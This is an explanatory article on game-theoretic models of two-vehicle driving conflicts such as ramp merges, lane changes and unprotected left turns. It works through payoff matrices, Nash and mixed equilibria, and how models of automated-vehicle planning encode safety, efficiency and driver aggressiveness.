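# Game-theoretic models of two-vehicle driving conflicts: merging, lane changing and unprotected left turns

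## The driving conflict and the game theory needed to describe it

A two-vehicle driving conflict occurs when two drivers head for the same piece of road at nearly the same time, so that at least one must change speed or path to avoid a collision. Common examples are merging from a ramp, changing lanes and turning left across oncoming traffic. Each driver's best action depends on what the other is about to do. Traffic researchers have modelled such conflicts since the 1990s with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other. Engineers later adopted the same kind of model to plan the movements of automated vehicles.

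The merging driver moves from a ramp or an adjacent lane into a lane that another vehicle already occupies. The through driver stays on course, in the target lane of a merge or in the oncoming lane of a left turn. The conflict point is where the two drivers' paths cross or join.

A driver on a ramp must enter the main lane before the ramp ends. This merge is a mandatory lane change, one that the route or the road forces on the driver. A driver who pulls out to pass a slow lorry makes a discretionary lane change, for speed or comfort, and loses little by abandoning it. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call the ramp merge a classic setting for two-player models because the merging vehicle has little room and time, and often has to deal with a single neighbour who may or may not yield.

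In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a signal phase that stops that traffic. The two vehicles' paths cross instead of merging, and the priority rule is clear. Dickinson wrote in the old paper *Rules of the Road* that a driver should turn left only when the turn does not interfere with other traffic. The drivers can still conflict under this rule, because the oncoming driver may slow down to let the other turn, and the turning driver may count on that.

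A definition from Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, fits all three manoeuvres well: two road users interact when their behaviour makes sense as a response to the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. When Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put pairs of people into a simplified merge, the drivers had only 4.9 seconds on average between taking control and reaching the merge point.

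The drivers also can't settle the matter by talking. An indicator light shows what one driver wants to do, but the other is free to ignore it. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians in Leeds, Munich and Athens and found that honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare. Pedestrians mostly judged by how the vehicle moved. Two drivers in closed cars at motorway speed probably find it no easier to communicate. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research in which one driver's false assumption that the other would yield was a key factor in fatal intersection crashes.

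### Gap acceptance, and the driver it leaves out

The older way to model these manoeuvres is gap acceptance. A gap is the time between two successive vehicles in the stream the driver wants to enter or cross. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (2018) gives the classical rule that the waiting driver accepts any gap above a critical size and rejects any shorter one. In the version that TU Delft's *Gap acceptance theory and models* describes as widely used, each driver has a personal critical gap that stays constant in a given situation, and the values vary across drivers, with a long tail of very careful people. Later versions add impatience, or separate the time a merge takes from the gap a driver requires before starting one.

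These refinements all model one driver's decision and treat the through driver as having none. Suppose a through driver is 100 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 30 metres per second. The available gap is 3.3 seconds, so a merging driver whose critical gap is 4 seconds waits. If the through driver slows to 24 metres per second, the gap grows to almost 4.2 seconds and becomes acceptable. The merging driver's choice therefore depends on whether the through driver will slow down, which the rule does not take into account.

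Observations on real roads supported the same conclusion. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020), in its review of merging models, notes that drivers begin to merge even when the gap is below the critical value, because they want to reach the main road as soon as possible. Wang (2006), in *A merging model for motorway traffic*, argued that the models oversimplify how drivers interact in a motorway merge because researchers had developed them mainly for urban intersections. Field observations in *Limited priority merge at unsignalized intersections* (1999) showed that the traffic that supposedly had priority reacted to merging vehicles. Its headways (the time between successive vehicles) lengthened, most of all when flows were high.

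The next paper in the same journal issue, Kita's *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999), modeled that reaction as a decision. Kita objected that most earlier studies looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car, although through cars often give way by changing lanes. Because each car affects the other, Kita argued, a model should treat both together, with each driver predicting the other's action and choosing the best response.

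### From drivers to players

Game theory is suited to two-vehicle driving conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as the tool for situations in which an agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do, and their best actions depend on what they expect from that agent.

A game has players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how strongly a driver prefers an outcome to the alternatives. In traffic models it usually reflects who gets through first, with a large loss for both drivers if they collide. An action is a best response if it gives the highest payoff against a particular action of the other player. An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than the alternatives whatever the other player does, so the player can choose it without predicting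 the other's action.

Lin and Tian's example of a merging game has a dominant strategy, although they remark that such strategies are rare in realistic traffic. In their matrix, a vehicle that yields gets 2 or 5, depending on whether the other merges early or late, and a vehicle that accelerates gets 1 or 3. Yielding is better in both cases, so that vehicle's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. The interesting driving games are those without a dominant strategy.

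The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In symbols, (s₁*, s₂*) is an equilibrium if u₁(s₁*, s₂*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂*) for every strategy s₁ open to player 1, where u₁ is that player's payoff, and the matching condition holds for player 2. An equilibrium is pure if both players choose a definite action and mixed if they choose among actions with fixed probabilities.

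In a small merging game, for example, the merging driver can merge or wait, and the through driver can yield or keep speed. Both choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the payoff table gives the merging driver's payoff first and the through driver's second.

| | Through driver yields | Through driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
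| **Merging driver waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

These payoffs are illustrative, and calibrating them to observed drivers is a separate task. A driver who goes first gets 3, and one who goes second gets 1, because the second driver loses a little time but the conflict is resolved. If both hold back, each gets 0, because both lose time and the conflict remains. If both go, each gets −10. The −10 is best read as an average over hard braking, swerving and the occasional crash, since a collision alone would warrant a far larger loss.

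The two payoffs in each cell add up to 4, −20, 0 and 4. Because these totals differ, the game is non-zero-sum, and one driver's gain is not always the other's loss. It is also a mixed-motive game, because both drivers want to avoid the −10 but each wants the 3. Kita's model is of the same type.

### Two ways to agree and one way to gamble

Neither driver has a dominant action. The merging driver does better to merge if the through driver yields (3 against 0) and to wait if the through driver keeps speed (1 against −10). Likewise, the through driver does better to keep speed if the merging driver waits (3 against 0) and to yield if the merging driver merges (1 against −10). The two Nash equilibria are merge/yield, with payoffs (3, 1), and wait/keep speed, with payoffs (1, 3). In each of the other two cells, either driver would do better by switching actions while the other did not.

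The payoffs therefore rule out half the outcomes in the table, but they don't determine which of the two equilibria occurs, and each driver prefers a different one. Something outside the matrix has to determine that, such as a right-of-way rule, one driver committing before the other responds (as in leader-follower games), or the drivers' positions and speeds. In the experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, neither driver had the right of way, but a driver whose speed and position would have put them further ahead at the merge point was more likely to go first. In five of the ten conditions with different starting positions or speeds, the same side went first every time. When the starting conditions were equal, each side went first about half the time.

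That even case is where the mixed equilibrium comes in. Let q be the probability that the through driver keeps speed. Merging then has an expected payoff of

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q,

and waiting has an expected payoff of

0(1 − q) + 1q = q.

Let q be the probability the merging driver assigns to the through driver being stubborn. The expected payoff is 3 − 13q from merging and q from waiting, so the driver should merge if q is below 3/14, or about 21%. This is a threshold rule like gap acceptance, but the threshold applies to a belief about the other driver. If q is 10%, merging is worth 1.7 and waiting 0.1, so the driver merges. If q is 30%, merging is worth −0.9 and waiting 0.3, so the driver waits.

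A merging driver is willing to randomise only when q = 3/14, because the two actions are then equally good. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same calculation applies to the through driver. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver therefore goes with probability 3/14 and holds back with probability 11/14.

Randomizing works out poorly for both drivers. Both go in (3/14)² = 9/196 of encounters, about 4.6%, and both hesitate in (11/14)² = 121/196, about 62%. Exactly one goes, which is what both want, in only the remaining third. Each driver's expected payoff is 3/14, or about 0.21. A driver who always gives way to an opponent who always goes does better, with a payoff of 1, the lower of the two payoffs in either pure equilibrium. If both drivers could see the same fair coin toss, and the merging driver went on heads and the through driver on tails, each would average 2.

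If the payoff when both drivers go is −100 instead of −10, they are less likely to both go but more likely to both hesitate. Each driver goes with probability 3/104, so both go in fewer than one encounter in a thousand and both hesitate in about 94%. The expected payoff falls to 0.03.

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's probability of going depends on the other driver's payoffs, because it must keep the other driver indifferent. This matters when the equilibrium is used as a prediction. Suppose the merging driver's payoff from a collision falls to −100 while the through driver's stays at −10. The merging driver still goes with probability 3/14, but the through driver's probability of going drops to 3/104. This is hard to believe as a description of a nervous driver on a ramp, since we would expect a greater fear of collision to make that driver more careful.

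Drivers also might not stay at such a point. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, studied games of this type using a learning model in which the two players come from separate populations and repeat actions that have worked well. In that model, mixed strategies are unstable and players settle on definite actions over time. If merging drivers and through drivers learned this way, we would expect them to develop a local custom about who goes first rather than continue to choose at random.

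A different model shows how much the 62% depends on the assumption that the drivers choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice. In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling simulated lane changes in which the vehicle in the main lane acts first and the joining vehicle responds. They ran groups of 30,000 encounters, with and without signals between the vehicles. On average, the main-lane vehicle made room and the other failed to use it in 1.6% of encounters, and it closed the gap but the other joined anyway in 1.1%. These mismatches were again worse for both vehicles than either orderly outcome, but they were rare because the second vehicle could respond to what the first had done. Both models' figures come from simulated drivers, so the comparison shows the effect of different assumptions, not how often real drivers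 hesitate.

### Leader, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Driving conflicts are often likened to Chicken, the game in which two motorists race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Chicken closely resembles the merging example but does not match it exactly. The payoffs in a symmetric game with two actions are usually written as T for going while the other yields, S for yielding while the other goes, R for both yielding and P for both going. The order of these four payoffs defines the game. *Review of Strategic Situations*, a set of example matrices from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives typical numbers for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

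| Game | Goes alone (T) | Yields alone (S) | Both yield (R) | Both go (P) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (the merging example) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −10 | T > S > R > P |
| Chicken (UMBC) | 2 | −2 | 0 | −10 | T > R > S > P |
| Prisoner's dilemma (UMBC) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | T > R > P > S |

A merge is not a prisoner's dilemma as long as P stands for anything like a crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are questioned separately, and each can stay silent or give evidence against the other. Giving evidence is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so both do it and end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. For "go" to be dominant in a merge, a driver facing another who is certain to go would have to prefer a collision to giving way. The lesson that individually rational players ruin each other therefore does not carry over in that form.

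Chicken and the merging example have the same two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other yields. Mutual caution is each player's second-best outcome in Chicken, because both drivers keep some dignity if both swerve. In the merging example it is the second worst, because a driver who hesitates would rather let the other go than have both slow down and start again. This order of payoffs defines the game called Leader. Merrick and Shafi illustrate it with two people at a turnstile, two cars at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and two drivers about to merge from two lanes into one. They add that a rule of thumb, such as flashing the headlights to concede the bridge, can keep the game from arising.

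The name Leader goes back to Rapoport (1967). *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* sorted the symmetric two-by-two games by the pressure on a player to abandon the cautious outcome, which results when each player chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. The merging driver could get −10 by merging but no worse than 0 by waiting, so the cautious choice is to wait. The through driver yields for the same reason. Both then get 0, and either would gain by going alone. In Chicken, a player who does so is an exploiter, who profits while the other is punished. In the merging example, the driver who goes alone gets 3 and the other gets 1, so both gain. Rapoport called a player who helps both, and themselves more, a leader. In either game, both players lose if both make the move.

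A driver who pushes in should therefore be judged differently in Chicken and Leader. Assertiveness makes the other driver worse off in Chicken, but slightly better off in Leader if that driver really was holding back. Excessive politeness in Leader leaves both drivers worse off.

The game two drivers are in can depend on fairly small details. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* notes that Chicken turns into Leader when the payoff for mutual cooperation falls below the payoff for giving way alone. A merging driver loses little if both drivers hesitate briefly with a long stretch of ramp ahead, but the same hesitation near the end of the ramp may force a full stop.

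The two drivers may rank the outcomes differently. If the through driver hates being cut in on and values yielding to a merging car at −1 instead of 1, that driver's payoffs have the order of Chicken, while the merging driver's still have the order of Leader. The two pure equilibria stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, the through driver's dislike of yielding makes the merging driver slightly more likely to go, with probability 1/4 instead of 3/14.

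## Turning a traffic scene into a game: actions, timing and payoffs

The merging example assumed two drivers, two actions each, one simultaneous choice, and payoffs picked for illustration. A real ramp has more vehicles, a driver can brake or accelerate by any amount at any moment, and the payoffs are not given. The modeller has to choose the players, actions, timing and payoffs before solving the game.

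### Choosing the two players

In a merge, the merging driver's opponent is usually the driver of the nearest vehicle behind in the target lane, who may have to brake. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) models merging on a Los Angeles freeway as a game between these two drivers. The vehicle ahead in the target lane limits the gap, but its driver makes no choice in the game. If the merging driver overtakes the vehicle ahead, or the driver behind passes the merging driver, a new game begins against a new opponent.

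A driver in the middle of three lanes may have a neighbour on each side. *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) treats this as two games, one with each neighbour, and the automated car chooses the result that gives it the better payoff.

Splitting a scene into pairs mainly saves computation. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, model junctions without signals or signs. The computation needed to solve a full leader-follower game grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, but using pairs let them simulate up to ten. Each vehicle scores each possible action against every other vehicle separately, then picks the action whose lowest score is highest.

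Splitting a scene into two-vehicle games leaves out the other driver's conflicts with third vehicles. Suppose a through driver would normally brake for a merging car but has a lorry close behind. The game between the two cars doesn't include the lorry, so it still predicts that the through driver will yield. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions can go wrong in this way, but argue that the error is tolerable for predicting who goes first, since a driver who would hold back against one rival will probably hold back against several. That seems right when the extra vehicle is another reason to slow down, but the argument doesn't cover cases like the lorry, where the extra vehicle is a reason not to brake.

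Splitting a scene into pairs can also leave it without an overall order. Suppose four vehicles reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each arm, and each driver gives way to the right. Every neighbouring pair has a clear order, but the four orders form a circle, so nobody goes first. Li and colleagues note that such a scene can end in deadlock, for human drivers as well as automated ones. Human drivers may themselves think in pairs. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, mention earlier work suggesting that people reason about games with many players as if there were only two.

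### Manoeuvres or accelerations

An action in the game can be a whole manoeuvre. In Kang and Rakha's model, the merging driver can change lanes into the adjacent gap, wait for the through driver to pass, or overtake the vehicle ahead and use the gap in front of it. The through driver can yield or block, which makes six outcomes. Kang and Rakha leave out lane changes by the through driver, arguing that these usually happen upstream, before any interaction with the merging driver. Kita, by contrast, treated such lane changes as a common way to yield.

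A manoeuvre such as "yield" is easy to interpret, but it doesn't specify how hard the car must brake. Kang and Rakha therefore add a second layer that turns the chosen manoeuvre into an acceleration using a car-following model, a rule for how a driver adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead.

Comparing such a model with recorded traffic requires the reverse step of inferring the manoeuvre from the trajectory. In *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, Ji and Levinson counted the merging driver as changing lanes if they accelerated at more than 2 m/s² and as staying if they braked harder than 3 m/s². Many drivers probably give way by just easing off the pedal, which falls between the two thresholds.

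The alternative is to make acceleration itself the action. In the model by Li and colleagues, each vehicle follows a fixed path and picks one of a few acceleration levels at every time step. Hang and colleagues combine a lane choice (left, stay or right) with any acceleration in a permitted range. Physics then determines where the vehicles end up, so the modeller doesn't have to guess what "yield" does to the gap. But the game no longer fits in a small table, so the modeller has to search for the equilibrium numerically. Li and colleagues think this tradeoff is worthwhile. They cite an earlier stop-or-go model in which almost half the simulation runs ended in deadlock when six vehicles interacted, which they attribute to its two-action limit and its neglect of vehicle motion.

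### When the drivers decide

Kang and Rakha start the game when the merging driver reaches the beginning of the acceleration lane. The game is simultaneous only in the sense that each driver chooses without knowing the other's choice, so they need not act at the same instant.

The assumption can reverse the result. *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) gives the following example costs for a lane change. Lower is better, and the lane-changing car's cost is listed first.

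| | Other car accelerates | Other car decelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Change lane** | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Stay** | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |

If both cars choose at once, changing lanes is dominant for the lane-changing car, because it costs 1 instead of 2 when the other car accelerates and 3 instead of 4 when it decelerates. The other car's best response is to decelerate, so the lane-changing car has a cost of 3 and the other car a cost of 4. If the lane-changing car commits first, the other car decelerates in response to a lane change and accelerates otherwise. Changing lanes then costs the first car 3 and staying costs it 2, so it stays, which is the solution in the paper. The numbers only illustrate the calculation, since they make changing lanes in front of an accelerating car the best outcome for the lane-changing driver, and few drivers would rank it that way.

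Real drivers also decide repeatedly, so many models use a receding horizon, in which a vehicle plans a few seconds ahead, executes the first step and plans again. Li and colleagues sum the predicted rewards over the horizon as R(1) + λR(2) + λ²R(3) + …, where λ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. They also include a reaction delay, so a driver can respond to another's action only at the next time step.

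Solving the game again every half second creates a new difficulty, because small changes in speed or distance can flip the answer. Kang and Rakha simulated a merging car at 75 km/h with a through driver 7.5 metres behind in traffic moving at about 90 km/h. When each game used only the current positions and speeds, the decision switched back and forth. Their remedy was to add up the payoffs from all the games so far:

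U(T) = u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + … + δᵀ⁻¹u(T).

With δ = 1.4, each half second counts 1.4 times as much as the one before. The merging driver now kept to the decision to wait until the through driver had passed. Drivers could still change their decisions despite the accumulated payoffs. In another simulated merge, the driver first tried to change lanes against a blocking opponent but gave up at the third decision point.

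Kang and Rakha call this a repeated game, although it is closer to a smoothing device. In a textbook repeated game, players also consider how their current action affects what the other player does later. On recorded merges, the version with memory was no more accurate than the version without it, so the evidence for including memory comes from the simulations.

### What goes into a payoff

Most models build a driver's payoff from a few measurable quantities, and the table gives the common ones. In the table, κ is a weight that the modeller sets, ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero, v is speed, a is acceleration and m is mass.

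| Term | Formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed | s | Kang and Rakha |
| Time headway | front-to-front distance ÷ follower's speed | s | Kang and Rakha |
| Gap distance | κ ÷ (gap² + ε) | gap in m | Hang and colleagues |
| Crash energy | ½ · m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · (v₁ − v₂)² | J | Ji and Levinson |
| Travel time | value of time × extra time | $ | Ji and Levinson |
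| Speed deficit | (v − target speed)² | m²/s² | Hang and colleagues |
| Remaining ramp | [max(distance needed − distance left, 0) ÷ distance needed]² | none | Kang and Rakha |
| Comfort | κ₁ · (forward a)² + κ₂ · (sideways a)² | a in m/s² | Hang and colleagues |

**Safety.** Suppose a merging car five metres long travels at 25 m/s, and a through driver approaches at 30 m/s with 25 metres of clear road between them. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If the merging car also travels at 30 m/s, the gap doesn't close and the time to collision is infinite. But the time headway is only one second, so the through driver would have little time to react if the merging car braked.

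Kang and Rakha combine the two measures in one safety score:

A = ½[tanh(TTC/t − 1) + tanh(headway/t − 1)].

TTC is the time to collision, and t is 3 seconds, or the time left to the end of the ramp if that is shorter. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With plenty of ramp left, the comfortable time to collision in the example contributes 0.58 and the short headway −0.58, so the score A is zero. At equal speeds, the time-to-collision term rises to 1 and the score to about 0.21. The safety part of the through driver's payoff is A for yielding and −A for blocking. On safety alone, the through driver is indifferent in the first case and slightly prefers yielding in the second.

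Ji and Levinson separate how likely a crash is from how bad it would be. They set the probability at exp[−(TTC/1.5)²] when the vehicles are closing, which gives 37% at a TTC of 1.5 seconds and 2% at 3 seconds. Severity depends on the energy lost if the two vehicles collide and stick together, which grows with the square of their speed difference. In their example of a 1,725 kg SUV and a 1,528 kg saloon, the loss is about 10 kilojoules at a difference of 5 m/s and about 41 kilojoules at 10 m/s. They then use a statistical model fitted to crash records to convert the energy into injuries and the injuries into a dollar cost.

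The 37% is hard to take literally, since drivers often come within 1.5 seconds of a collision and brake in time. When Ji and Levinson calibrated the model to recorded lane changes, they multiplied the crash cost by 0.00032 to put it on the same scale as the cost of time. Part of that reduction probably corrects for a formula that greatly overestimates the probability of a crash.

The right measure of severity also depends on the manoeuvre. Li and colleagues base their collision penalty on the product of the two speeds and on how far the vehicles' outlines overlap, which is sensible at a crossing. In a merge, the energy formula is usually more accurate. For two cars travelling side by side at 30 m/s, for example, the Li product is large, while the energy formula gives zero.

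**Efficiency.** Ji and Levinson assume that time is worth $25 an hour, so a three-second delay costs about two cents. Hang and colleagues penalise the squared difference between a car's speed and a target speed, which is the lower of the speed limit and the speed of the car ahead. Driving 10 m/s below the target is therefore penalised four times as heavily as driving 5 m/s below it.

Neither term accounts for a merging driver who is moving fast and running out of road. Kang and Rakha therefore treat the end of the ramp as a stopped car and calculate the distance a driver would need to keep the current speed safely. If that distance is 100 metres, the ramp term is 0 with 150 metres left, 0.25 with 50 metres left and 0.81 with 10 metres left. This term enters only the payoff for changing lanes, so the pressure to merge increases towards the end of the ramp.

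The comfort term squares the acceleration, so braking at 3 m/s² is penalized nine times as heavily as braking at 1 m/s². Its sideways part applies only when the car changes lanes.

A modeller can enforce a traffic rule by removing the actions that break it. Li and colleagues do this with speed limits and with the requirement to turn left from the left-turn lane. Right of way is harder to enforce this way because drivers do violate it. Li and colleagues instead use it to decide which driver of a pair is the leader, giving priority first to the driver nearer the junction, then to the one coming from the right, then to the one going straight while the other turns. The last criterion favours the through driver in an unprotected left turn. The leader also assumes a smaller safety zone around both vehicles, so the leader is penalised less for the same gap between them. A follower may still enter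 while the leader is in the junction if their actions barely conflict.

### Adding the terms up

The usual way to combine these terms is a weighted sum:

J = w₁ · safety cost + w₂ · comfort cost + w₃ · efficiency cost.

The driver minimises J, or maximises −J if the model uses payoffs. The terms of J have different units, so the weights must convert between units as well as reflect how much the driver cares about each term. A weight of 1 on a speed deficit in m²/s² can't be compared directly with a weight of 1 on a time to collision in seconds. Kang and Rakha warn that mixing correlated variables in different units can produce a trivial equilibrium, so they rewrote their payoffs without units. Ji and Levinson express theirs in dollars instead.

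The overall scale of the payoffs does not affect a Nash equilibrium. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every best response unchanged. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, calls this a widely used fact and proves that, among transformations that work on each player and strategy separately, no others always preserve the equilibria. In the merging example, multiplying the merging driver's payoffs by 10 and adding 5 turns 3, −10, 0 and 1 into 35, −95, 5 and 15, but that driver is still indifferent when the through driver keeps speed with probability 3/14.

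The scale does matter if drivers make errors. In a common model of errors, the logit rule, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(λu(b)) over all available actions b,

where u is the expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. Take a merging driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that the through driver will keep speed. Merging is worth 1.7 and waiting 0.1. With λ = 1, this driver merges with probability 83%. If we divide all the payoffs by 10, the probability falls to 54%, and if we multiply them by 10 it is practically 100%. Adding a constant changes nothing.

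Wright and Leyton-Brown observe that this sensitivity makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake. The sensitivity also means that a fitted λ is meaningful only with the units of the payoffs. A modeller who measures payoffs in cents instead of dollars needs a λ one hundredth as large to describe the same driver.

### Three ways to make a driver aggressive

Most models represent differences between drivers with an aggressiveness parameter. This parameter can raise the weight on progress, discount risk so that the driver behaves as if a conflict were less likely or less severe, or shrink the smallest gap the driver will accept. For example, a merging driver with a critical gap of 3 seconds takes a 3.3-second gap that a more careful driver, with a critical gap of 4 seconds, would refuse. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*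 (2020) builds both aggressiveness and inattentiveness into the payoffs. Some models instead vary how much a driver cares about the other driver's payoff.

In a Nash model with only a safety term and a progress term, doubling the weight on progress has the same effect as halving the weight on safety, because the payoffs in the first case are twice those in the second. An observer therefore can't distinguish an ambitious driver from a reckless one by their choices. With logit errors, the two differ a little, because the driver with the larger weights has larger payoff differences between actions and makes fewer mistakes. Accepting a smaller gap has a different effect, because it changes where the driver begins to see a conflict.

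The direction of the parameter needs checking in each model. Ji and Levinson write the total cost as γ × expected crash cost + (1 − γ) × time cost, with γ between 0 and 1. They assign γ = 0.6 to the driver they describe as aggressive and γ = 0.4 to the one they describe as more polite. But in this formula a higher γ puts more weight on avoiding a crash, so the "aggressive" driver is the more cautious of the two.

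### A driving-style cost function in detail

Hang and colleagues use the first approach, a higher weight on progress, in a model meant to let an automated car drive in an aggressive, normal or conservative style. The car chooses an acceleration and a lane action σ, which is −1 for left, 0 for staying and 1 for right. Its cost is the weighted sum of safety, comfort and efficiency. The safety cost is

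(σ² − 1)² × cost relative to the car ahead + σ² × cost relative to the car in the target lane.

The squares act as a switch. If the car stays in its lane, only the car ahead counts, and if it changes lanes in either direction, only the through driver counts. The cost relative to the through driver is

κᵥ · L · (speed difference)² + κₛ ÷ (gap² + ε),

where L is 1 if the merging car is slower than the through driver and 0 otherwise. Pulling out in front of a faster car is therefore costly, while pulling out in front of a slower one costs only what the gap itself implies. Halving the gap from 10 metres to 5 quadruples the second part.

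The through driver can only accelerate or brake. When the merging car changes lanes, both drivers' payoffs include the same safety penalty, but each has a separate term for comfort and speed. The drivers therefore have mixed motives, because they share the danger but only the one who gives way is delayed.

The three styles differ only in the weights they give to the safety, comfort and efficiency costs. For example, suppose that merging now has a safety cost of 8, a comfort cost of 4 and an efficiency cost of 1, while waiting has costs of 2, 2 and 9. These costs are invented, but the weights come from the model.

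| Style | Safety weight | Comfort weight | Efficiency weight | Cost of merging now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 10% | 80% | **2.0** | 7.6 |
| Normal | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.4 | **3.4** |
| Conservative | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.5 | **2.7** |

The aggressive car merges, and the other two wait. All three face the same physical situation.

Hang and colleagues tested the three driving styles in a simulated merge where the lane was about to end. The merging car started 2 metres ahead of the through car and was travelling at 20 m/s, while the through car was travelling at 15 m/s. In the Nash version of the game, the aggressive car accelerated hard and decided to change lanes after 2.2 seconds, with a gap of 14 metres. The normal car built up its lead more gradually and decided after 5.0 seconds, with a gap of 18 metres. The conservative car slowed down and decided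 after 7.0 seconds, when the through car was already slightly ahead. The aggressive car's safety cost was about twelve times the conservative car's, but its efficiency cost was less than a third of the conservative car's. In a separate overtaking test, the aggressive and normal cars pulled out to the left, while the conservative car stayed behind the slow vehicle.

These results show that the weights have the effects their names suggest, but not that real drivers have such weights. Hang and colleagues found in the NGSIM recordings that aggressive drivers went faster, accelerated harder and followed more closely, which supports the direction of the differences. The percentages are based on earlier literature on driving styles. A weight of 80% also doesn't mean that efficiency makes up 80% of the decision, since the κ values inside each term affect its size before the weight is applied.

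### An aggressive driver in the merging example

The second approach, a discount on risk, fits easily into the running example. Let the merging driver's aggressiveness be β, between 0 and 1, and replace the −10 for a contested merge with

−10(1 − β) + 3β = −10 + 13β.

The merging driver acts as if there were a probability β that the through driver would back down at the last moment and the merge would succeed. When β = 0, the game is unchanged. When β = 0.5, the contested merge is worth −3.5 to the merging driver. The through driver's payoffs do not depend on β.

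If the through driver keeps speed, waiting is worth 1 and merging is worth −10 + 13β, so merging is better when β is above 11/13, or about 0.85. Merging is also better when the through driver yields (3 against 0), so it is dominant above that threshold. The through driver then gets 1 for yielding and −10 for keeping speed, which makes merge/yield the only equilibrium. It is plausible that a driver who is sure to go gets the road when the other driver knows this.

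Below 11/13, the game still has the same two pure equilibria and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, the merging driver still merges with probability 3/14, which depends only on the through driver's payoffs. The probability q that the through driver keeps speed does change, because it has to make the merging driver indifferent:

3(1 − q) + (−10 + 13β)q = q, so q = 3/(14 − 13β).

Raising β from 0 to 0.5 therefore raises q from 3/14 to 0.4. The through driver's probability of yielding falls from 11/14 to 0.6.

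| β | Merging driver merges | Through driver yields | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 60% | 8.6% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 17% | 17.9% |
| 0.9 (only equilibrium) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

This result is as odd for an aggressive driver as it was for a nervous one. As the merging driver becomes bolder, they merge no more often, and the through driver yields less often. Then, once β passes 11/13, the merging driver always goes and the through driver always yields.

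The same result appears in any game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, gives the example of drivers and police. In equilibrium, a larger fine for speeding changes how often the police patrol but not how often drivers speed.

People in experiments don't behave like this. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports choices from three versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The mixed equilibrium predicts that the first player will choose the first option 50% of the time in all three versions. Players in that role chose it 52% of the time when all the winning prizes were 8, 96% when the prize for matching on that option rose to 32, and 8% when that prize fell to 4.4. The second player came much closer to the prediction, choosing the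 first option 16% of the time when the prize was 32 (12.5% in equilibrium) and 80% when it was 4.4 (91% in equilibrium).

So although the equilibrium predicted roughly how people respond to an opponent's incentives, it was badly wrong about how they respond to their own. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) also found, in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, systematic departures from the mixed equilibrium in a variety of two-by-two games. Drivers may well depart from it further, because a through driver can't see a stranger's β and, without some idea of it, has no reason to adjust to it as the equilibrium requires.

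β has a more believable effect when the merging driver acts on a belief about how often through drivers keep speed. The formula 3/(14 − 13β) also gives the highest such probability at which merging is still worthwhile, which is 21% at β = 0 and 40% at β = 0.5. If a careful driver (β = 0) and an aggressive one (β = 0.5) both expect 30% of through drivers to keep speed, the careful driver waits and the aggressive one merges. This difference disappears in the mixed equilibrium because through drivers are assumed to keep speed more often as β rises, by exactly enough to cancel it.

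The pure equilibria don't restore the effect by themselves, because merge/yield and wait/keep speed are both equilibria at every β below 11/13, and β doesn't determine which one the drivers play. To make a moderately aggressive driver go first more often, a model needs a further assumption, such as a rule for choosing between the equilibria, an order of moves that depends on how aggressive the driver is, or errors that become rarer the more they reduce the driver's payoff.

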